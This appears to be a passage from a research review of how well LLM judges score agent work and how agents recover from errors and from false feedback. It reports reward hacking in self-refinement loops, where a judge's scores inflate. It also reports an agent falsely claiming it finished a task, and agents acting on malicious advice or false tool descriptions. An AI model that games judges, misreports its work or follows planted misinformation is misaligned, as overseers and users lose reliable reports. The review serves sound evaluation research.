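The result also depends on the simulator's design. None of its four properties represents trust, so a testimonial can affect signups only by making the page longer or heavier. Real visitors might find it persuasive. Park and Choi acknowledge that other weights would change the size of the effect. They defend the general pattern by citing research on online experiments, which found that about two thirds of the ideas experts consider plausible either fail to improve the intended measure or make it worse.

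The sample is small, with three runs per gate, one agent model and one main task, and the final counts varied widely. The runs with the simulator gate ended at 130, 117 and 92, the lowest almost matching the 91 in the self-claim run above. Signups in the simulation also respond immediately and without noise. On a real site, a small rise or fall could be chance, so a gate that accepts any increase would also make false acceptances.

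Another three runs tested whether the simulator gate worked better because of its verdicts or because it gave the agent the exact count. The final count averaged 110.0 when the agent saw only "accepted" or "rejected", and 113.0 when it also saw the numbers. This suggests that the gate's advantage came mostly from its verdicts, though three runs cannot rule out a moderate effect of the numbers. The paper's results give the same share of useless proposals for all three gates, but a later section contradicts this by describing a lower share under the simulator gate.

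Park and Choi also changed the definition of their main measure. Their draft plan counted an accepted change as a mirage only if signups stayed exactly the same. By that definition, all three gates have a mirage rate of zero, because every useless change that the first two gates accepted reduced signups. Counting reductions as well makes more sense, and they report results under both definitions. But the headline result depends on the new definition, and they had not frozen their plan before the experiment. They also changed the apparatus between versions, although the three gates ranked in the same order on the main measure.

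*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a larger comparison of judges with and without access, using 516 finished runs on 155 tasks in web research, files and databases, and office documents. One kind of judge read only the record of the run. The other could also use tools to search the web or inspect the files, databases and documents the agent left behind. Because the runs were already finished, the judges' verdicts did not affect an agent's later work.

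The measure was F1, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* for the runs that a judge passes:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

With access to the environment, GPT-5 mini's score rose from 59.0% to 72.4% and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5% to 77.3%. Replacing GPT-5 mini with Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 75.1% without access, would have helped slightly more than giving GPT-5 mini access. On file tasks, however, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell from about 70% to 62.7% with access.

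A poor judge can still get a respectable F1 score. The published error rates imply that 58 of the 129 runs on file tasks were successful, so a judge that passed every run would have an F1 of 62.0%. GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 both scored about 60% on these tasks without access. The separate error rates are more useful for deciding which changes an agent may keep.

| Judge and type of task | False acceptance, record only | False acceptance, with access | False rejection, record only | False rejection, with access |
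|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, files | 42% | 38% | 34% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, files | 50% | 49% | 30% | 9% |
| GPT-5 mini, spreadsheets | 37% | 9% | 35% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, spreadsheets | 33% | 19% | 28% | 21% |

Access to the files made DeepSeek-V3.2 much less likely to reject good work, but it still accepted about half of the failed runs. If it had decided which changes an agent could keep, it would have preserved most real progress but done little to keep faults out. False acceptances fell much further on spreadsheet tasks, though this result comes from only 38 runs.

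Shi and colleagues also examined why judges with tools were wrong. For DeepSeek-V3.2 on file tasks, they attribute about 93% of the errors to misreading what a tool returned or drawing the wrong conclusion from correct evidence, and about 7% to not using a tool or using the wrong one. In one task, the agent had to move all files with duplicate content into a separate folder, but it left one copy of each in place. The judge compared the files, found every duplicate pair and considered the strict reading of the task. It still passed the run because it found the agent's looser reading defensible.

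In another case, the agent was supposed to find a paper and rename it "answer.html". The judge looked for the file and wrote that the agent had not created it, but the verdict was recorded as a pass. The researchers suspect that the judge reached its token limit or that the software read the wrong part of its output, neither of which better evidence would have prevented.

More context can make a judge less accurate. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, studied an earlier kind of loop in which one model acted as both author and judge. The author revised a college application essay five times, and the judge gave each version feedback and scores from 1 to 10. Every revision replaced the last, whatever its scores. Human annotators scored the same essays using the same guide, and each annotator saw only one version of any essay.

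With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge and the humans gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the human scores and stayed high, even when the humans thought the last revision had made the essays worse. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation.

The researchers also gave each essay to a copy of the judge that had not seen the earlier versions or feedback, and its scores stayed close to the human scores. When the author and the judge in the loop saw different amounts of the history, the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores was no longer statistically significant. Sharing history therefore seems to have inflated the scores, possibly because it led both copies of the model to misread the scoring guide in the same way.

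Park and Choi's judge also saw the agent's account of each change and its own past verdicts. Park and Choi did not test whether the judge would have done better without this information. However, their judge and agent were different models, which may reduce the effect. Model quality mattered in the essay loop too. With GPT-4 in both roles, the judge's scores were still too high, but they were closer to the human scores, and the human scores rose in the later revisions.

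## How often and how fast agents recover from their own errors

When the agent's own claims or a judge controlled Park and Choi's web page, the agent never saw the signup count, so it could not tell when it had made the page worse. An agent that operates a computer usually sees the result of each action, and can sometimes notice a mistake and undo it without help. Several teams have measured how often this happens. Their agents were recovering from their own mistakes or, in some tests, from mistakes another agent had made before they took over, and none was dealing with a judge's false score.

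### 1,403 errors in ReInBench

ReInBench, a dataset by Duan and colleagues, gives the most direct measurements of recovery time. It covers 1,259 recorded runs with 1,403 errors. In 986 of the runs, agents based on three models did desktop tasks from the OSWorld benchmark, such as browsing, editing documents and moving data between applications. In the other 273, an agent based on GPT-5 did tasks on websites.

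For each error, the team marked the step at which it began (the onset) and, where the record showed them, the steps at which the agent recognised it and recovered. An agent could show recognition by explicitly acknowledging the error or visibly trying to correct it. In the flight search described earlier, the error began at step 3, the agent recognised it two steps later, at step 5, and corrected it three steps after that, at step 8.

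An agent can recover by undoing the error or by finding another valid route. Failed attempts to fix an error count as part of that error, but an error that returns after a recovery counts as a new one.

By these rules, agents resolved 725 of the errors (51.7%) without outside help. In 172 of these cases they showed no sign of recognising a problem.

| Agent's model | Tasks | Runs | Errors | Recovered | Errors left per 100 runs |
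|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Desktop | 304 | 588 | 268 (45.6%) | 105 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Desktop | 339 | 343 | 226 (65.9%) | 35 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Desktop | 343 | 271 | 165 (60.9%) | 31 |
| GPT-5 | Web | 273 | 201 | 66 (32.8%) | 49 |

A higher recovery share does not always mean fewer unresolved errors, as the last column, calculated from the published counts, shows. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from a larger share of its errors than Kimi K2.5, but Kimi made fewer errors and left slightly fewer unresolved. Recovery shares also depend on which tasks are counted. On tasks where all three desktop agents made errors, Kimi's share fell to 52.7%, while Sonnet 4.5's was 64.4% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 43.8%.

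The share on web tasks may be low for several reasons. The web runs used a different model and different agent software from the desktop runs. The web records also contain no screenshots, and the annotators could accept a change to a page or field only if later feedback or page data supported it, so they may have missed some real recoveries.

### How many steps recovery took

The median time from onset to recovery was two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks. The slowest recovery took 78 steps on desktop tasks and 48 on web tasks. All three models tested on desktop tasks had a median of two steps, although some recovered more often than others.

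Duan and colleagues write that agents often recover "within a few steps", but this describes only the errors that agents recovered from. The desktop median comes from the 600 of 659 recoveries that had a clear start and end, and the web median comes from all 66. The paper shows the full distribution only as a graph, but the medians give a minimum for the share of all errors that agents recovered from quickly. Agents recovered from at least 300 of the 1,202 desktop errors (25%) within two steps, and from at least 33 of the 201 web errors (16%) within three. The true shares are at most 55% for desktop and 33% for web, the proportions of errors that agents recovered from before the run ended.

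Agents usually recognised an error in about one step, but the time they took to correct it varied more. In 73.3% of the desktop recoveries with a visible moment of recognition, the agent removed the error within two steps of that moment. These cases, about 373 in total, make up 31% of all desktop errors.

Recognition looks fast partly because these figures leave out the errors that agents never fixed. In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 619 failed runs in which the agent had not undone a decisive error. The error took a median of 17 steps to become visible in the record. In 60% of the cases where it became visible, it did so only at the final step. In one run, Kimi-K3 had to place a user's usual restaurant order. It failed to open the order history at step 3 but carried on, and the error became visible at step 43, when the agent falsely reported that it had finished.

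The median of two steps comes only from errors that agents fixed, and the median of 17 steps only from errors that spoiled the whole run, so neither describes errors in general.

Hu and colleagues also restarted six agents from points up to 25 steps after their own errors, without telling them that anything was wrong. The agents recognised between 7.8% and 44.0% of the errors, depending on the agent and the starting point. Even with three attempts, no agent completed more than 25.5% of the tasks from any starting point. Runs in which the agent recognised the error succeeded only slightly more often than the others (15.6% compared with 12.2%). Low success rates are to be expected, because the agent had already failed each task once.

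### Later errors and finished tasks

Duan and colleagues also looked at whether agents that recover from one error do better on later ones. They examined 613 pairs of errors, each pair from a single run in which the agent had recovered from the first error before the second began. The agent recovered from the second error in 76.0% of cases when both errors were of the same type, such as typing into the wrong field twice, and in 47.5% when the types differed.

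The researchers suggest that agents reuse what they learned from the first recovery. But the same pattern can arise without learning, because some types of error are easier to fix. Suppose half of all errors are of an easy type, which agents recover from 80% of the time, and half are of a hard type, which they recover from 20% of the time. An error the agent has recovered from is then 80% likely to be of the easy type. The agent will recover from the next error of the same type in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of cases, and from the next error of the other type in only 32%.

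The pairs also overlap. A run with five errors, each fixed before the next began, contributes ten pairs, while a run with two contributes one. A few agents that kept making and fixing the same mistake could therefore strongly influence the 76.0%.

When agents recovered from two errors of the same type, the later recovery was no slower than the earlier one in 79.4% of pairs. For errors of different types, the figure was 52.5%. Both figures include ties, which are likely because the typical recovery takes two steps. If a quarter of the pairs were ties and agents learned nothing, the later recovery would still be no slower in 62.5% of pairs. Testing whether agents learned or the errors were just easy would require comparing copies of the same run, some with the earlier recovery in the record and some without.

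In the 727 runs that contained errors, agents completed 60.0% of the tasks when they recovered from every error, 18.0% when they recovered from some, and 20.6% when they recovered from none.

Easier tasks and more capable agents could raise both recovery and completion. The two are also directly linked, because an agent can't finish a task until it gets past any error blocking it. Partial recovery requires at least two errors, so that group excludes runs with only one, which may have been easier. About a fifth of the runs with no recovery still succeeded, presumably because the errors did not affect the result. Forty percent of the runs in which every recorded error was gone still failed, perhaps because the agents ran out of steps or the annotators missed an error.

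### Predicting which errors will last

Duan and colleagues built a program called ReCoF to predict, when an agent makes an error, whether the agent will fix it by itself. ReCoF receives the task and up to five recent steps, ending with the error. With accurate predictions, a developer could direct outside help to the errors the agent would not fix.

ReCoF combines predictions from several classifiers and a language model, GLM-5.3-Flash. The classifiers, trained on earlier errors, detect patterns in the text and screenshots. The language model uses the same steps to predict whether the agent will recover, and its prediction changes the weight of each classifier. In simplified form, classifier *j* has the weight *w*ⱼ + *v*ⱼ if the language model predicts no recovery, and *w*ⱼ − *v*ⱼ if it predicts recovery. ReCoF learns both *w*ⱼ and *v*ⱼ from past outcomes.

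The team tested it on 238 desktop errors from tasks outside the training data. A "lasting" error is one the agent did not fix before the run ended. The counts in the table were calculated from the published rates.

| Agent's model | Lasting errors | Caught by the language model alone | Caught by ReCoF | Share of ReCoF's alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53 of 120 | 57% | 75% | 70% |
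| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23 of 63 | 57% | 64% | 72% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18 of 55 | 44% | 59% | 71% |

ReCoF caught more of the lasting errors for all three agents, but about three in ten of its alarms would have interrupted an agent that was going to recover. The figures for Kimi come from only 18 lasting errors. The researchers told ReCoF which step contained the error, so the test does not measure whether it could find errors in a live run. They also did not test whether acting on its alarms helps agents finish more tasks.

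It may sometimes be easy to predict whether an agent will recover from an error. When an agent wrongly declares a task finished, the run ends and the agent can't correct the mistake. Hu and colleagues traced 23.5% of the failures they studied to errors in deciding when to stop.

### Why other studies find less recovery

Recovery rates were much lower in three other tests than in ReInBench, but each test measured something different. Li and Cai (2026), in *ReflectPO*, measured recovery in Qwen3-8B, a small open model, before training it to recover more often. Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, imitated memory faults by flipping two bits in one of a model's weights. Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026), in *SecondChance*, restarted 12 models from saved points just after an agent had made an error.

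| Study | Agents | What counts as recovery | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues | Four models on desktop and web tasks | The error or its effect is gone before the run ends | 51.7% of errors |
| Li and Cai | Qwen3-8B on function calls and customer service | A later step corrects the error and the record confirms it | 18.74% of faulty steps |
| Rubey and colleagues | Three models with a damaged weight | The agent completes the task despite a malformed tool call | 3.3–25.9%, depending on the model |
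| Dokme and colleagues | GPT-6.1-sol, the best of 12 models, without help | The agent fixes the error, completes the task and meets all other requirements | 16% of runs |

Qwen3-8B is much smaller than the models in ReInBench, which probably explains part of the difference. It made at least one error in 84% of its runs and corrected all its errors in only 14% of those runs. On customer service tasks from tau2-bench, it made an error in 96% of its runs, and the rate of complete recovery fell to 3.4%.

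Li and Cai also define recovery more narrowly, requiring a later step to take remedial action, so an agent that leaves a loop without doing so does not count as having recovered. If we leave out the 172 ReInBench recoveries in which the agent did not visibly recognize the error, ReInBench's recovery share falls from 51.7% to 39.4%, still about twice Qwen3-8B's.

More of the gap could arise because ReInBench counts a repeated error once, while Li and Cai count every faulty step. Suppose an agent makes one error and fixes it immediately, then makes another error in four steps and never fixes it. ReInBench would count this as recovery from one of two errors (50%), but Li and Cai would count it as recovery from one of five faulty steps (20%).

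Recovery also depends on how the software reports the error. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on tool errors that it could fix by repeating the call. When the error appeared in the tool's reply, the model never took the right next action in 60 conversations. When the software removed the failed call and reported the error in the user's turn, the model took the right action every time. The software made both changes together, so the test does not show which of them mattered.

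Qwen3-8B was also right every time the tool's reply contained an error it could not fix and the correct action was to stop. This suggests that it tended to give up after any error in a tool's reply. When the software reported such errors in the user's turn instead, the model stopped in only 60% of conversations. Llama-3.1-8B showed the opposite pattern for errors in the tool's reply. It was correct 98% of the time when it should have repeated the call and 2% of the time when it should have stopped. Either model would appear to handle errors well in a test that used only the kind of error it usually got right.

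Rubey and colleagues found that when a run included a malformed tool call, the agent still completed the task in 24.4% of runs with Qwen3.6-27B, 25.9% with Qwen3.8-27B and 3.3% with Granite4.1-30B. Some agents noticed that an intended change had not happened and issued a corrected call. Others compared the call with the tool's specification and rewrote it. These figures could understate how often agents fixed the call itself, because they exclude runs in which the agent repaired its call but failed the task for another reason.

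The same study reports 0% recovery when the damaged model repeated a single token until it reached its output limit. Such output contains no valid action, so the benchmark ended the run before the agent could recover. The weight also stayed damaged throughout each run, whereas in ordinary use a model has intact weights when it tries to correct an error.

Dokme and colleagues measure fixing an error separately from finishing the task. They used 129 natural errors from open models, so most agents faced a mistake made by another model. Without help, GPT-6.1-sol fixed the error in 21% of its runs and met every requirement in 16%. Across all 12 models, both figures were about 2%. Telling the agents that an error existed, or where it was, made little difference for most models. When agents received a description of the error and repair guidance, they fixed the error in 11% of runs.

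The choice of errors helps explain these low rates. Every error in the set had changed the environment and still needed repair, and many gave no warning. For example, when an agent turns on roaming for the wrong phone line, the tool reports success. ReInBench also includes slips that are obvious on the next screen.

Dokme and colleagues proved that 15 of the 129 errors in the set could not be repaired, and couldn't establish whether 57 others could. They also checked 30 runs state by state to see how long a repair remained possible. In nine of these runs, the faulty action itself made repair impossible, so extra steps would not have helped. In 14, the agent could still have fixed the error at the end of the run.

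Their results also show that task success is an imperfect sign of recovery. On AppWorld, 40 of 84 successful runs left the original error in place, and in some of these a duplicate payment remained. Conversely, Llama-3.3-70B fixed 26% of the errors on tau2-bench with repair guidance but never achieved a complete recovery. On function-calling tasks, agents later undid the fix in 13 of the 84 runs where they had fixed the error with guidance.

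How a study selects its cases can determine the recovery rate in advance. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined 95 runs, all of them failed, and recorded the earliest fault in each whose effects carried through to the failure. An agent or a tool flagged a deviation in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error. This does not imply a recovery rate of zero, because the selection excluded any fault that an agent had fully repaired.

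### Judge error in the recovery labels

Most of these studies use language models to decide whether an agent recovered, so false scores can affect the recovery rates too. For ReInBench, GPT-6.1-sol and GLM-5.3-Flash labelled the runs independently, and three researchers then checked every label. When the models disagreed, the researchers re-examined the whole run together. But the researchers could see the models' labels and explanations while checking, which may have influenced them, and the paper doesn't report how often they agreed with each other.

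The dataset could easily omit errors that both models overlooked. Agents probably recovered from those errors less often than from the recorded ones, because an agent that corrects a mistake often draws attention to it. If the annotators missed 200 errors from which agents never recovered, the true recovery share would be 45.2%.

ReCoF's measured accuracy may also be too high, because GLM-5.3-Flash helped create the labels and produces one of ReCoF's two kinds of prediction. If the model misreads a run in the same way both times and the researchers do not correct the label, a wrong prediction counts as correct.

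In ReflectPO, GPT-5.6 Terra alone decided which steps were faulty and which of them the agent later corrected. Let *p* be the true recovery rate, *a* the share of unrecovered errors that the judge wrongly counts as recovered, and *r* the share of real recoveries that it misses. The measured rate is then

*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*a*.

If *a* and *r* are both 10%, a measured rate of 18.74% corresponds to a true rate of about 11%. The same error rates would barely change ReInBench's 51.7%, because near 50% the two kinds of mistake almost cancel out. Li and Cai told their judge to be conservative, which could make the measured rate too low instead. With *a* at 2% and *r* at 30%, the true rate would be about 25%. Li and Cai also averaged three evaluations, which reduces random variation but does not correct a mistake that the judge makes every time.

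Li and Cai had a stronger model write hints at points where the agent had gone wrong, let the agent continue from there, and removed the hints before training on the new runs. The share of faulty steps the trained model recovered from was 2.5 percentage points higher than for a version trained with an ordinary method. Using the same judge for both versions removes some of the judge's error from this comparison. But if training also changes how the agent writes about its mistakes, the judge might count the new wording as a recovery, even though its instructions said not to count mere claims of a fix.

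Measured recovery time also depends on which step is labeled as the start of the error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* used Claude to mark where each fault began. In 37 of 88 runs, Claude marked an earlier step than the one human annotators marked as decisive. Both labels can be right, because Claude's was for the first deviation and the annotators' was for the step whose correction would have prevented the failure. In a study of recovery, using the earlier label would make the same recovery look slower.

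Dokme and colleagues avoid much of this problem by checking the environment's state to decide whether an agent fixed an error. This check misses errors that don't change the state, such as when an agent gives a customer wrong information but changes no records.

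## Whether agents recover when they are told something false

When an agent makes its own mistake, the next screen often reveals it. A false score is harder to deal with because it gives the agent wrong information about its work. A direct test of recovery would give an agent a false score partway through a run and count the steps until the damage is gone. A limited search found no such experiment, although one may exist. The available evidence is indirect and comes from agents that received warnings, critiques or false information about their environment.

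### Warnings and critiques in the middle of a run

The closest experiment is by Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*. They trained a small judge to predict during a run whether the agent would fail. When the predicted chance of failure exceeded 60%, the software either undid the last action and let the agent try again, or left the action in place and added a warning. The judge could intervene up to three times in a run of at most 15 actions.

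The judge predicted failure well, with an AUROC of 0.94 on tasks outside its training data, but its interventions often lowered agents' success rates. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several searches, MiniMax-M2.1 succeeded in 64.0% of runs without the judge and 35–39% with it. GLM-4.7 succeeded in 70.3% without it and 66.7–70.3% with it. The judge helped slightly on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, where it raised Qwen-3-8B's success rate from 5.8% to at most 8.6%.

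Vasudev and colleagues explain these results with three rates. Let *p* be the share of tasks that the agent fails without the judge, *r* the share of those failures that become successes with it, and *d* the share of successes that become failures. Then

change in success rate = *pr* − (1 − *p*)*d*.

In a pilot on ALFWorld, *p* was about 89%, *r* about 12% and *d* about 56%, which gives a gain of 4.5 percentage points.

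However, *r* and *d* may be poor measures of the judge's effect, because the runs with and without it were separate attempts. Suppose chance alone decides which 11% of tasks an agent completes. A second attempt without any judge would then turn 11% of the failures into successes and 89% of the successes into failures. A recovery rate of 12% could therefore arise without any real recovery. The study also doesn't separate correct warnings from false ones or count the steps that followed a warning.

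Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, came closer to the necessary design. For each step of a recorded run, they replayed the run up to that step, inserted a message and let the agent continue to the end. The message was a reflection by the agent's own model, a critique, an action chosen by a stronger model, or advice based on past failures. They produced about 82,000 continuations of 1,864 runs.

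In AppWorld runs that had originally succeeded, every kind of message inserted at a random step lowered the average completion rate, by up to 14 percentage points for Gemma-4-31B and 32 for Qwen3.6-35B. A successful run can only stay the same or get worse, so chance differences between continuations may explain part of this drop. The researchers also did not make the messages false, and a critique can be right about a fault that the agent would have fixed anyway. Still, the size of the drop suggests that interrupting sound work is risky.

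The closest evidence on false acceptances comes from a loop without an environment. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models answered questions about medical images and revised their answers over five turns with feedback from a judge. Among answers that were wrong at the start, the cumulative false acceptance rate reached 87.67%, and average accuracy fell from 41.20% to 38.58%. Accepting answers that are already wrong cannot lower accuracy, so some correct answers must have become wrong. False rejections may have caused some of these changes. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) reports a similar pattern in debates between models, with more answers changing from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

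Agents may also act on feedback they have reason to doubt. In *Under the Influence* (2026), malicious advice significantly lowered agents' performance, even though their estimates of the advised actions' value were negative on average.

Agents often fail to recover even when feedback is specific. In *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026), agents received a message that pinpointed the problem in a tool call. They recovered in 37.0% of cases on the kind of task used to train the detector and in 29.3% on other tasks. A low recovery rate after false scores would therefore be hard to interpret without the rate after true scores.

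### One outdated observation in a household

*When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a paired experiment of this kind with false observations. An agent based on Qwen3-14B worked on long household tasks in ALFWorld. A quarter of the way through a run, the software replaced the agent's current observation with the one from two actions earlier, without changing the household itself.

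After 0, 1, 2 or 4 further actions, the researchers split the run into two copies with the same history. In one copy, the agent continued as usual. In the other, the software first performed an extra "look" action and showed the agent the current state. The model always chose its most likely next word, so random word choice would not cause differences between the copies.

A pair is a rescue if the agent fails without the fresh look and succeeds with it, and a harm if the reverse happens. Success counts as 1 and failure as 0. If *Y*₀ is the outcome without the fresh look and *Y*₁ the outcome with it, the effect on one task is *Y*₁ − *Y*₀, which is +1 for a rescue, −1 for a harm and 0 otherwise. The average effect is therefore the rescue rate minus the harm rate.

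The table covers 93 tasks that the agent completes when nothing interferes. Effects are in percentage points, and the two separate effects for a delay of one action are calculated from the published counts.

| Actions before the fresh look | Effect after a correct observation | Effect after an outdated observation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.5 | +7.5 | 14.0 |
| 1 | −6.5 | +11.8 | 18.3 |
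| 2 | Not given separately | Not given separately | 15.1 |
| 4 | Not given separately | Not given separately | 14.0 |

At every delay, the fresh look helped more after an outdated observation than without one, but the estimates are imprecise. For an immediate look, the 95% confidence interval is −3.2 to 18.3 points for the effect after an outdated observation, and 2.2 to 24.7 points for the difference between the two effects. The data can't show whether waiting one or four actions before looking matters.

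The averages also don't show how many outcomes changed. In the full set of 106 tasks, which includes 13 that the agent fails anyway, the look raised success after an outdated observation by 6.6 points, a net gain of seven tasks from 17 rescues and 10 harms. An intervention with seven rescues and no harms would have the same average effect but be much safer to use. After a correct observation, the look produced 2 rescues and 6 harms.

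In the copies without a fresh look, the agent still completed 63 of the 93 tasks after the outdated observation, according to the published counts. This is the closest the study comes to measuring how often the agent recovers from false information. But the outdated observation may not have mattered in some of those 63 tasks, and Xiao and colleagues did not count the steps to recovery.

False information reduced task completion more than missing information did. On a separate set of 75 tasks, the agent completed 61 with correct observations, 54 when a notice replaced one observation, and 45 when that observation was instead two actions out of date.

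Correct information may not be the main reason that a fresh look helps. In another test, with 67 tasks and a delay of four actions, the look rescued ten tasks. Eight of those ten also succeeded when the software performed the look but hid the result from the agent. The full look raised success by 13.4 percentage points and the hidden look by 10.4, while asking the agent to reconsider its plan without an extra action raised it by only 1.5. Perhaps an extra action is sometimes enough to move the agent off a failing path.

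Because a fresh look can also do harm, Xiao and colleagues built a program that decides when to take one. It estimates the chance that an observation was wrong, the chance of success without a look (*p*₀) and the chance of success with one (*p*₁). It then calculates

(1 − *p*₀)*p*₁ − 2*p*₀(1 − *p*₁).

The first term is high when a rescue seems likely, and the second, which counts double, is high when a harm seems likely. The program looks again only if the result is at least zero and the estimated chances of a wrong observation and of failure are both high enough.

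The researchers tested the program on the separate set of 75 tasks, running each task with a correct, a missing, a slightly outdated and a more outdated observation. Successes rose from 211 to 220 of the 300 runs (70.33% to 73.33%), with 11 runs changing from failure to success and 2 from success to failure. Nine of the 11 gains and both losses came from runs with the more outdated observation, where the success rate rose from 60.00% to 69.33%. The program never took a fresh look when the observation was correct.

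Predicting how much a look would help may not have added much. A simpler rule, which only estimates whether an observation was wrong and was tuned to intervene about as often, gained 2.00 points, with six rescues and no harms. The one-point difference between the two methods could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −0.67 to 2.67).

### False information that agents have to check

In the household, the agent receives correct observations after every later action. In other settings, an agent recovers only if it checks again. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Tools Fail* with 400 tasks that use simulated tools, such as stock-price lookups and flight bookings. The first call to a chosen tool returns an error in one version and a well-formed but false answer in the other. Repeating the call fixes the problem in both.

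| Model | Warned about tool failures | No fault | First call returns an error | First call returns a false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 77.0% | 49.0% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 76.3% | 75.5% | 27.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | No | 71.3% | 59.8% | 6.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | 68.8% | 65.3% | 43.3% |

These are success rates for the whole task. Without a warning, both models usually failed after receiving a false answer, even though repeating the call once would have corrected it. A general warning in the prompt helped considerably, which suggests that the models could often have detected the false answer but didn't check it.

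How long the false information continues also matters. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) changed the search results an agent received while answering HotpotQA questions. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B on 300 questions. F1 measures the word overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one, from 0 to 100.

| Search results | F1 |
|---|---|
| Correct throughout | 44.8 |
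| Misleading at first, then correct | 39.1 |
| None | 22.3 |
| Wrong but on a related topic throughout | 9.5 |
| Unrelated to the search throughout | 4.7 |

The agent regained most of its performance when correct results returned, but otherwise did worse than with no search results at all. GPT-4o showed the same pattern, scoring 52.7 without results and 2.8 with unrelated ones. However, in another test in the same paper, which measured success differently, a false first result alone accounted for a large share of the total damage for Qwen2.5-7B. The 39.1 may therefore understate the lasting harm from one early error.

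A judge's false score may be more like the persistent case, since a judge can be consistent even when it is wrong, as the judge in Im's study was. If a fault stays uncorrected, such a judge may wrongly accept it again each time it scores the work. The loss could be much smaller than in these search tests, though, because an agent often has other evidence about its work.

False instructions can be as hard to notice as false results. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) edited the descriptions of tools available to an agent based on Hunyuan-3-High. In one description, they falsely stated that the tool could read only certain types of file. The tool still worked normally, so the agent received no error message that would reveal the false description.

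False descriptions lowered the success rate by 21.1 percentage points (a net loss of 4 tasks out of 19), compared with 4.3 points for adding a fake tool (1 out of 23) and 5.3 for removing a real one (1 out of 19). The researchers suggest that fake and missing tools are easier to notice or work around, but the samples are too small to establish this, and the groups contained different tasks.

Xu and colleagues also read 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed after a change to its inputs but succeeded without the change. In 27 of them, the agent never wrote that a value or conclusion might be wrong. In 13, its first visible error was to accept a corrupted value and use it in later work. Some of the changes removed information or added irrelevant material instead of introducing false claims. The sample excluded every run in which the agent succeeded despite the change, so it can't show how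 often expressing doubt leads to recovery.

### The same false claim from different sources

An agent's response also depends on where a claim appears to come from. Research on this grew out of *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang and colleagues, 2023). According to *The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026), the earlier paper found that models reviewing their own reasoning without outside feedback often failed to improve their answers and sometimes made them worse.

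Chen and colleagues also describe later work that revised these findings. Tyen and colleagues found in 2024 that models could fix an error when they knew where it was but struggled to find it. In 2025, Tsui found that models often corrected errors from outside sources but missed them in their own reasoning, and that adding the word "Wait" helped. Other researchers trained models to correct themselves. These results suggest that the earlier failures happened partly because models did not notice their errors, rather than because they could not fix them.

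To isolate the effect of a false claim's source, Chen and colleagues inserted a claim such as 5 × 16 = 96 into a model's reasoning. They kept only tasks in which the model continued for two turns without correcting the claim, then asked the model to check its reasoning. In some versions, they also repeated the claim word for word as a user's message, a tool's reply or an entry in the system's memory. A judge based on Qwen2.5-72B decided whether the model explicitly rejected the claim.

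The study covers 12 combinations of model and subject, with 30 tasks each. The table gives the share of tasks in which the model rejected the claim, calculated from the published increases.

| Model and subject | Own reasoning only | Repeated by user | Repeated by tool | Repeated in memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, arithmetic | 16.7% | 43.3% | 43.3% | 70.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, arithmetic | 0% | 60.0% | 3.3% | 86.7% |
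| Llama-3.3-70B, logic | 0% | 93.3% | 26.7% | 76.7% |
| GPT-4o, arithmetic | 40.0% | 90.0% | 86.7% | 83.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, arithmetic | 53.3% | 93.3% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| gpt-oss-20B, arithmetic | 76.7% | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |

In 10 of the 12 combinations, at least one outside source produced a statistically significant increase in the rejection rate. Repetition alone did not explain the increase. Qwen2.5-72B's rejection rate rose by 6.7 percentage points when the claim was repeated within the model's own reasoning, by 23.3 points when neutral markers set the claim apart without naming a source, and by 53.3 points when the claim was presented as memory.

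These rates measure how often the models rejected a false claim, not how often they recovered from it. The models often calculated the right answer without mentioning the claim, and changing the claim's source barely changed the accuracy of their final answers. The figures also overstate how often models miss the error in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only tasks in which the model had missed it.

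A separate test used tasks that the models could solve correctly and measured how often they adopted an inserted claim in their final answer. Qwen2.5-72B adopted false arithmetic in 83.3% of cases when it came from the model's own reasoning, but in no more than 3.3% when it came from an outside source. When the researchers told the model to treat its memory as true and not to check it, adoption rose from 3.3% to 70.0%.

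Agents might therefore resist a judge's false claims if they can check the claims and are allowed to reject them. In many loops, however, the agent's instructions are to act on the judge's verdict. A bare score of 2 out of 5 also gives the agent less to check than a calculation such as 5 × 16, because it does not identify a fault.

### How a direct test could work

The test would start with recorded runs in which the ground truth shows whether each step is sound. Researchers would replay a run up to one scored step and make two copies. The agent would receive the true score in one copy and a false score in the other, and would continue from there in both. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) uses a similar method for ordinary errors. It replays a successful run, leads the agent into an error and allows a limited number of steps for recovery.

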